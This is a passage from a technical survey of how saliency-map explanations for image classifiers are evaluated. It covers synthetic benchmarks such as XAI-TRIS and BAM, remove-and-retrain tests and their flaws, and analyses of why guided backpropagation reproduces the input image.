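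They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. Their main score is the probability that a random signal pixel has a larger absolute value in the saliency map than a random pixel without signal. A random map scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect map scores 1.

At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1 when their maps were averaged over many images. LRP and SHAP scored moderately, and LIME stayed near 0.6. LRP gave much less weight to the lower left corner, which contains only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor. Klaus-Robert Müller helped develop both PatternNet and the benchmark, but he had also helped invent LRP, so a preference for his own methods would not explain this ranking.

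PatternNet and PatternAttribution have an advantage in this test because the signal is in the same place in every image. Wilming and colleagues noticed that each method's maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. A fixed picture of the two signal blobs would get a perfect score while explaining nothing about any particular image.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) made the task harder with images of 64 by 64 pixels and four-block shapes like Tetris pieces. In two of its four tasks, a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner determines the class. One of these tasks adds the shape to the background, and the other multiplies the background by it. In the third task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary. In the fourth, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

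Each task has 40,000 images for each of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes background pixels beside the shape resemble the noise underneath it, so a classifier can subtract them to remove that noise. Such pixels are called suppressors. Clark and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers. One of their scores is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the shape, which is similar to a measure in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022.

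Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, and no method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best on the task with two signed shapes, but worse when the shapes moved. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which finds edges without using the network, beat nearly all the saliency methods in both the task with moving shapes and the task with two signed shapes. Clark and colleagues had raised the contrast until the classifiers reached 80 per cent accuracy, and they warn that this made the moving shapes stand out unusually clearly.

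The accuracy figures suggest that the classifiers did use the suppressors. With independent noise, the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the image and the linear classifier was right 89.7 per cent of the time. With smoothed noise, the weight was only 0.02, yet accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The classifier probably used nearby pixels to cancel the background. If so, some scores that the benchmark counts as false positives correctly describe what the classifier did.

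The task with two signed shapes also shows a problem with the statistical definition of importance. Each shape is positive in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is related to the class, and every pixel would be unimportant under Wilming and colleagues' criterion. Clark and colleagues incorrectly say that their ground truth agrees with this criterion here, although they also accept pixels linked to the class by construction. Like a suppressor, the pixels of these shapes are useless alone but useful in combination. The benchmark treats the shapes and suppressors differently because the experimenters designed the shapes as the signal and the noise as the background.

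*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still tests methods on the XAI-TRIS images. It also uses brain scans with artificial lesions, which have more irregular shapes and more realistic backgrounds.

### Photographs with captions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote a word at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, which gave the network a second source of evidence about the class. In one version of the data, the word always named the right class. In the others, each word had a set probability, up to 100 per cent, of being replaced by a random one. The team trained four networks, each on captions with a different level of noise.

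A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, Kim and colleagues tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied on the picture. For cabs, accuracy stayed high at every noise level, even when the training captions were always right. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption, and accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable.

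They then asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps from the networks trained with 0 and 100 per cent noise. Each worker did six tasks for one network, covering the three classes and both methods. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. Workers also rated their confidence.

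The workers identified the more important source 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong source. For cabs, with the network trained with perfect captions, they thought the caption mattered more. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

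The maps informed people poorly in this test, but the result does not show that the maps themselves were wrong. A caption has sharp letters in a small area, so it may catch the eye even if its total attribution is low. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much attribution fell on each source.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" rightly calls its ground truth approximate. If a network classifies images accurately without captions, the picture alone is enough, but the network may still use a caption when there is one. A more direct test would be to caption a picture of a cab "zebra" and see which class the network predicts.

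The experiment was also meant to support the researchers' own method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV produces a score for a concept, such as stripes, rather than a map. It takes example images of the concept and finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them from random images. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class for which a small step in this direction raises the class score. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely followed the accuracy measurements. The workers did not judge TCAV results, so the study doesn't compare how well people understand them with how well they understand saliency maps.

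### Plants with coloured parts

In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) also objected that object boxes leave out context. They introduced an8Flower, a collection of computer-generated images of a potted plant, which they believed was the first dataset designed for evaluating explanations. It has three versions:

- In the first, the colour of the flower determines which of six classes the plant belongs to.
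- In the second, the same six colours can appear on either the flower or the stem, which gives twelve classes.
- In the third, one class has small balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem.

For each class, they rendered the plant from 40 viewpoints and then cropped and rotated the pictures to make 1,000 images. The program also produced a mask of the part that distinguishes the class. To score a map, they kept the pixels above a series of thresholds and measured their intersection over union with the mask.

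Oramas and colleagues report that their own method had the highest average overlap. It selects the internal filters that best predict each class, then displays them with a modified form of guided backpropagation. This is another case of a method scoring best on a test designed by its inventors. They acknowledge that their method has an extra training step that the others lack.

In the first version, an accurate network must use the flower, since nothing else differs between the classes. But a single petal is enough to reveal the colour. If a network used only a quarter of the flower and a map marked exactly that quarter, the map's overlap with the whole flower would be only 0.25.

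The third version is more ambiguous because a network could look only for balls and put every plant without them in the thorn class. Its evidence for that class would be the bare flower, while the mask marks the thorns. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem in their fixed-shape tasks by counting both possible positions as important in every image, since an empty position is as informative as a filled one.

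### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, extended the approach with BAM, a dataset of 100,000 images. They cut objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

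Both networks see the same images, but the first should rely far more on the object than the second does. Yang and Kim checked this by removing either the object or the scene. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |
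| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Each network depends on one source and performs well without the other. This is much stronger evidence than the masks in an8Flower, and better than the caption experiment, which removed only one of the two sources.

Yang and Kim avoided claims about the exact importance of any pixel and tested only comparisons. They averaged the scores over a region and used three metrics:

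- The model contrast score is the average attribution on the object in the object network minus the average in the scene network. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. Higher is better.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the pasted object gets a lower average score than the piece of scene it covers. The scene network was usually more confident without the object, so the object should count for less.
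- The input independence rate uses an added patch that looks like a dog but barely changes the network's outputs. An optimisation procedure creates the patch for each image. The rate is the share of images in which the average score of the region changes by less than 10 per cent.

| Metric | Best methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | TCAV, then Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad came next; the plain gradient scored low |
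| Input dependence rate | Grad-CAM and the gradient | Random regions scored about 50 per cent |
| Input independence rate | Grad-CAM and the gradient | Most other methods gave the patch much higher scores in over 80 per cent of images |

Only Grad-CAM scored near the top on all three metrics, although TCAV could be tested only on the first. Guided backpropagation's maps changed little between networks and kept showing the edges of the dog. The gradient did well at comparing images but poorly at comparing networks, so Yang and Kim recommend choosing a method by the metric that matters for the application.

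Grad-CAM's success is little evidence of how well it captures fine detail, because Yang and Kim scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene. A coarse map can distinguish regions that large, and the metrics don't measure where the scores lie within them.

The third metric also has a weakness. An added patch can leave the output unchanged because some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same total amount. A complete method such as Integrated Gradients could then correctly give the patch positive and negative values that cancel. Yang and Kim kept only the positive values, so the patch would appear important. A map with the same value everywhere would get a perfect score on this metric, though it would fail the other two.

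In another experiment, Yang and Kim varied how important a pasted dog was for classifying scenes. They trained ten networks, with the dog in every image of one class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies bamboo forests when it appears only there, but becomes less informative as it appears in more classes, until it carries no information about the scene. They measured how far accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog, and compared this with how each method's scores for the dog changed. TCAV's scores followed the drop in accuracy most closely, with Grad-CAM's just behind.

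The control was coarser than intended. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points when the dog appeared in one class and by 14 points when it appeared in six, but hardly changed when it appeared in seven or more. The networks apparently fell into two groups, those that relied on the dog and those that did not, so a method could get a high correlation by telling these groups apart.

### Planted evidence and the evidence a network uses

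Planting evidence in images determines what a network can learn from them, but the network may learn only part of it. In the XAI-TRIS tasks with fixed shapes, a network could use only the upper left corner and treat the absence of a T as a sign of an L. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only some of the important pixels. Their score based on the share of attribution that falls on the shapes allows for this, because a map that marks one block of a shape can score as well as a map that marks all four. A score based on overlap with the whole shape would penalise the first map even if it correctly showed what the network used.

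A network may also use pixels outside the planted region, as it does with suppressors. The masks then omit pixels that influence the network, so an accurate map loses points for marking them. Hooker and colleagues also needed to know which inputs were informative when they used artificial data to check their retraining test.

Yang and Kim removed the evidence and measured accuracy, which can show that a network depends on a region but not which pixels within it matter, or how much. The object network depends on the dog, but it may recognise it by the ears, the fur or the outline. BAM can therefore be used to detect a map that marks the dog as important to the wrong network, but not to choose between two maps that mark different parts of the dog.

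## Removing pixels and retraining the network, 2018

Hooker and colleagues posted Remove And Retrain (ROAR) in June 2018 and published it in 2019. This deletion test retrains the network on images with pixels removed, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the network's unfamiliarity with damaged images.

### Training on damaged images

A ROAR test of one saliency method has five steps:

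1. Train a network on the original images and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores, and replace the top share with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a network of the same architecture from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

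A map is judged better if the network is less accurate after retraining on images with the top-ranked pixels replaced. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Birdsnap (about 50,000 photographs of 500 bird species) and Food 101 (101,000 photographs of dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image. They also ran the opposite test, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets and, with five trainings on each, 2,700 networks.

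Two of the rankings were controls that ignore the network. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, which finds edges with a fixed formula. A map that reflects what the network learned should do better than either.

The random control also shows why retraining matters. The network classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were missing, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the fall in the ordinary deletion test therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images. Photographs are also so redundant that a random tenth of the pixels is usually enough to recognise the subject.

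### The check with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The sign of the random number $z$ determines the class $y$. The vector $a$ is non-zero only for the first four features. The vector $d$ sets the strength of the noise $\eta$ in each of the 16 features, and $\epsilon$ adds a little independent noise to each.

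Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, as in the ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone, which was 75 per cent of the features. They concluded that the ordinary test had made a bad ranking look good.

But the original model did use those 12 features. The shared noise is roughly ten times as strong as the signal, and the best linear model uses all the features to cancel it. The 12 features are suppressors, like the second input in Kindermans and colleagues' example. Without them, the original weights no longer cancel the noise, but a new model can learn to cancel it with the remaining four features. Both tests were therefore correct, because the ordinary test detected which features the original model used and ROAR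 detected where the information about the class was.

### Accuracy after retraining

The table gives the accuracy in per cent after 90 per cent of the pixels were removed. Lower is better, except in the first row.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
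| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad of guided backpropagation | 64.93 | 47.71 | 69.19 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of guided backpropagation | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
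| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |
| VarGrad of Integrated Gradients | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |
| VarGrad of guided backpropagation | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every share of pixels removed, but in their results guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three collections when 10 per cent of pixels were removed (72.29 against 72.65 per cent on ImageNet).

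SmoothGrad made Integrated Gradients worse and took 15 times the computation. On Birdsnap, removing the half of the pixels that this combination ranked highest left accuracy at 66.65 per cent, the same as for unaltered photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad improved the rankings, and accuracy fell sharply whichever basic method they averaged.

The three basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, which put pixels with large negative values last. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map uses absolute values, which rank such pixels near the top. Squaring the values produces the same ranking as taking absolute values, and when the values were squared, all three methods did slightly better than random. The often repeated finding that they are no better than chance therefore applies only to their signed versions. Zhang, Li and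 colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, remark that theoretically well-founded methods such as Integrated Gradients score relatively low in removal tests, which in ROAR is partly due to the use of signed values.

SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than the basic methods did when their values were squared, so squaring alone does not explain its success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason to future work.

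### A different network, and redundant evidence

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts ROAR among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images. ROAR does this by retraining the network, however, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is a surrogate, so conclusions drawn from it may not hold for the original.

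Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information.

Redundant features can put a faithful saliency map at a disadvantage in ROAR (Remove and Retrain). Suppose a bird has a red head and a striped wing, either of which identifies the species, and the original network uses only the head. A faithful map marks the head. After those pixels are removed, the new network learns to use the wing, and accuracy stays high. A map that marks the whole bird gets a better ROAR score because removing both features lowers accuracy more, even though the original network did not use the wing.

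Hooker and colleagues concede that in extreme cases a random ranking can beat the best possible one. If a simple model uses only one of two redundant features, a perfect map ranks that feature first, but removing it doesn't reduce accuracy because the retrained model can use the other. A random ranking may lead to both being removed. Recomputing the map after each retraining would solve this, but it required too much computation at their scale. They consider it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the prediction, though a trained network may not use every feature that could contribute.

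*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related limitation of ROAR. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map gives the pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, matching the differences, and another gives 2, 1 and 0. A new model can separate the images as long as either of the first two pixels remains. Accuracy therefore falls only at the second deletion for both maps, and ROAR gives them the same result. In noisy photographs, each deletion may reduce accuracy a little, so the effect should be weaker there.

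Park and colleagues propose subtracting the map from the image gradually instead of deleting whole pixels. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, then turns the result back into a natural-looking picture before retraining. The score therefore also depends on how well the diffusion model does this.

### Holes that reveal the class

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears where the object was. The new network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

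Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested how much a network can learn from the positions of the deleted pixels alone in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels to delete. With masks from SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for full images. Each map explains the answer of a network that has seen the whole image, so the shape of the mask can give the new network some information about that answer.

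They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can become. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the fill has a single colour, the mask is plainly visible in the image, and a small network could tell filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors. The third term is then zero, so all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

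Rong and colleagues therefore made the missing pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. For example, if the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, a program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

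They tested this fill on Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They removed pixels starting with either the most or the least important, with and without retraining, and compared the resulting rankings of the eight methods. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, neighbour fill | Food 101, constant fill | Food 101, neighbour fill |
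|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

When removed pixels were filled in from their neighbours, retraining hardly changed the rankings of the saliency methods. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Retraining still changed the accuracies a great deal. When 90 per cent of the pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy was 60 per cent with retraining and 25 per cent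 without. ROAD can therefore replace retraining for ranking methods, but not for estimating how much information remains.

The results on Food 101, which has larger photographs, give less support to the claim that ROAD is consistent. Without retraining, the two removal orders agreed less when using the neighbour fill than when using the constant one, and the correlation was about zero. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together here, so small differences could change the ranking.

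The mask can also make the two removal orders contradict each other when the removed pixels are filled with a constant. A mask that reveals the class makes the retrained network more accurate in both tests. Higher accuracy counts against the map when the test removes the important pixels, but in its favour when the test keeps them.

### One large hole or many small ones

Even if the holes reveal nothing, their shape affects how much useful information is left in the picture. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two ways of deleting pixels without a saliency map, either single pixels at random or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

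| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30 per cent | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50 per cent | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70 per cent | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90 per cent | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Removing random pixels leaves some of every part of a bird visible, while removing a large rectangle can hide the whole bird. A random rectangle therefore scores much better on this test than random pixels, although neither contains any information about the network.

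Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network works. It still lowered accuracy after retraining, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby lowered it in 74. Under ROAD the figures were 78 and 76, so the neighbour fill does not stop smooth maps from scoring better. Some of the individual differences were small.

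They also measured the roughness of each method's masks, meaning how much neighbouring values differ. In linear fits for each dataset and share of removed pixels, roughness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between methods.

A better score after blurring does not prove that the test is wrong. Blurring may make it easier to see which region a noisy map favours, just as averaging noisy measurements can bring them closer to the truth without adding a new measurement. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against the test, because it contains no hidden information to bring out.

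Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which the better score is clearly undeserved. Each image has two random black-or-white pixels, and the first determines the label. One network relies on the first pixel and another on the second, and each network's map marks the pixel it relies on. A new network trained without the first pixel can only guess, while one trained without the second loses no accuracy, so the map that faithfully marks the second pixel gets the worst possible score. If a processing step changes both maps so that they always mark the first pixel, the average ROAR score improves, even though the maps no longer reveal anything about the networks.

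Results for Grad-CAM fit this pattern. Hooker and colleagues had not tested it, but Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap and found that Grad-CAM did much better than gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Their own method computes gradients after disabling the neurons that matter least for the given image. A coarser version of it beat Grad-CAM, but the detailed version did not. They suggest that smooth maps cover a feature completely, while grainy ones leave parts of it in the image for the retrained network to use.

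### How far the squared and variance methods keep their lead

Information in the masks cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well on large photographs, because it would have raised the accuracy of the retrained networks. On ImageNet, that accuracy fell to 10 or 11 per cent when these methods averaged gradients. But the information may have made the other methods look worse than they are, especially SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, whose masks contained so much information on CIFAR-10.

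The shape of the holes is a more serious problem. Hooker and colleagues compared compact holes with randomly scattered pixels, which are a weak control. When 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, accuracy on Birdsnap fell to between 5 and 16 per cent with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and accuracy on CUB-200 fell to 5 per cent with a random rectangle. Accuracy can therefore fall very low even when the pixels are chosen without any knowledge of the network. The datasets and training procedures differ, so these results do not show that the rectangle is as good as the two methods.

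In the Keep And Retrain test, the squared methods no longer performed best. When only the top tenth of the pixels remained, ImageNet accuracy was 63.25 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients, 63.60 for random pixels and 70.38 for plain Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues gave this test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range. The result also depends partly on how the remaining pixels are arranged, since scattered pixels preserve a rough version of the whole picture, while a compact patch may show only part of the object.

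The lead also depended on the images. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues repeated ROAR with a constant fill for the four versions of Integrated Gradients. The plain method came first, followed by VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad. With the neighbour fill, SmoothGrad came first, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad took the last two places. Under ROAD, however, SmoothGrad-Squared with guided backpropagation remained among the best of the eight methods.

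SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are therefore good at finding compact regions of large photographs whose removal destroys most of the information about the class. It is much less certain that the original network relied on those regions. Swapping the masks between photographs would be one way to separate the effect of shape, because the holes would keep their shapes but no longer correspond to the picture.

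## Randomizing the weights and the labels, 2018

A saliency map that shows what a network has learned should change when researchers replace the network's weights with random values. They can check this without knowing which pixels the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (October 2018), Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled training labels. Two earlier studies had found that some popular maps depend surprisingly little on the output they are supposed to explain.

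### Backward passes that barely depend on the chosen neuron

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) treats the gradient, the deconvnet and a close relative of guided backpropagation as variants of one procedure, which sends a signal from a chosen neuron back to the image. The procedure also uses information from the forward pass. Switches record where the maxima were in the max-pooling layers, and masks record which units were on in the ReLU layers. The gradient and guided backpropagation use both, while the deconvnet uses only the switches.

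Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the stored switches and masks fixed for a photograph and changed only the starting point of the backward pass. They started from the most active neuron, then from a randomly chosen neuron, and then from a random positive mixture of all neurons. In the last layer of AlexNet before the softmax, where each neuron represents a class, each method produced nearly the same picture from all three starting points. The switches and masks therefore determined most of the picture.

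To find out how much the stored information reveals about an image, they trained other networks to reconstruct the image from it and the original network's output. With both switches and masks, the error was 15 per cent lower than with switches alone and 46 per cent lower than with masks alone. They compare this with the known fact that an image, which is a sum of waves, keeps its edges visible if we randomize the strength of each wave but keep its position. Similarly, switches and masks record where features are but not how strong they are.

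The maps were still good at finding objects. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with annotated outlines, a segmentation program reached an average intersection over union of 57.1 per cent when it started from AlexNet's gradient maps, and 55.6 per cent with maps from the relative of guided backpropagation. A fixed blob scored 46.3 per cent, and an earlier method designed for the task scored 57.3 per cent. The network had not learned to classify more than half of the 445 categories in the test. The maps apparently mark whatever object stands out in the foreground, so a method can do well on a localisation test without explaining the score of any particular class.

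### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In May 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offered a mathematical reason why guided backpropagation and the deconvnet give clear pictures that hardly depend on the class. They analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer:

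$$S_c(x) = \sum_j \sum_i V_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^T y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the *j*-th patch of the image, $w_i$ is the *i*-th of $N$ filters, and $V_{ij}$ is the weight that connects this filter at this position to the score of class *c*. The network is untrained. Every value in the filters and the output weights is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The argument has five steps:

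1. Guided backpropagation sends the positive output weights back through the filters that were on. Patch *j* receives the sum of these filters, each multiplied by its output weight.
2. If there are many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times its expected value. The filters and output weights are independent, so their expected values can be worked out separately and multiplied.
3. The expected value of $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})$ is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This number is positive and the same for every class.
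4. The filters that were on all point roughly towards the patch, since their product with it is positive. Their sideways components cancel on average, which leaves $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times the patch, scaled to length one.
5. Adding up the overlapping patches gives a copy of the image, provided that all patches have about the same length and we ignore the borders.

In symbols, patch *j* receives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^T y_j > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{N s^2}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

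where the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The class has dropped out of the right side, and so have the filters.

A small example shows why the gradient and the deconvnet do not do this. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears twice, with output weights of 1 and −1.

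| Method | What it adds up | Result for the patch (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with weights 1 and −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | All four filters with weight 1 | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) and (1, −1) with weight 1 | (2, 0) |

Only guided backpropagation returns a multiple of the patch. For the patch (0, 1), it would return (0, 2). Reversing all the output weights, as choosing another class might do, would not change this result. In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect, and Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient and the deconvnet produce approximately Gaussian noise.

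Max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. A pooling layer passes on the largest activation in a neighbourhood, which usually comes from an active filter. The switches record where that activation was, so the deconvnet sends its signal back mainly through active filters. The match with guided backpropagation is never perfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

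The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each filter covers the whole image, so the number needed becomes impractical. Their experiments were consistent with this. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but only noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

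For deeper random networks, the derivation needs another approximation, which ignores the influence of any single weight on whether a unit is on. Trained networks do not satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation recovers part of the image in trained networks. The first filters respond mainly to edges, so smooth patches activate few of them and fade from the recovered image. Later layers remove more patches.

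To explain why the result still does not depend on the class, they compared the weights of two randomly picked neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the histograms were almost the same. They inferred that a backward pass from any neuron in that layer gives almost the same picture. This argument is weaker than the proof for random networks, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but have their large weights on different features.

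The evidence for trained networks is therefore mostly experimental. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

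These results are good evidence against guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, but weaker evidence for the gradient, because the gradient's maps for two classes also differed greatly in the random network, where they were noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that AlexNet's gradient maps for different neurons look alike. The findings may disagree because the networks differed, and because two maps can differ greatly pixel by pixel even when the same region of the photograph is bright in both.

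In a last experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as the number of trained convolutional layers grew, but training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they randomized only one layer of a trained network, randomizing the first layer had the largest effect and blurred the picture. Guided backpropagation thus depends on the learned filters, especially the early ones, but hardly on the layers that combine their outputs into a decision.

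### Replacing the weights from the top down

Earlier in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had tested saliency maps on networks with random weights in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used 200 images from each dataset and drew the broad conclusion that random and trained networks give similar maps. Even the maps from the gradient and Integrated Gradients stayed remarkably consistent, after an initial drop, as the network deteriorated. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced this paper, added experiments and measures, and judged the gradient more favourably.

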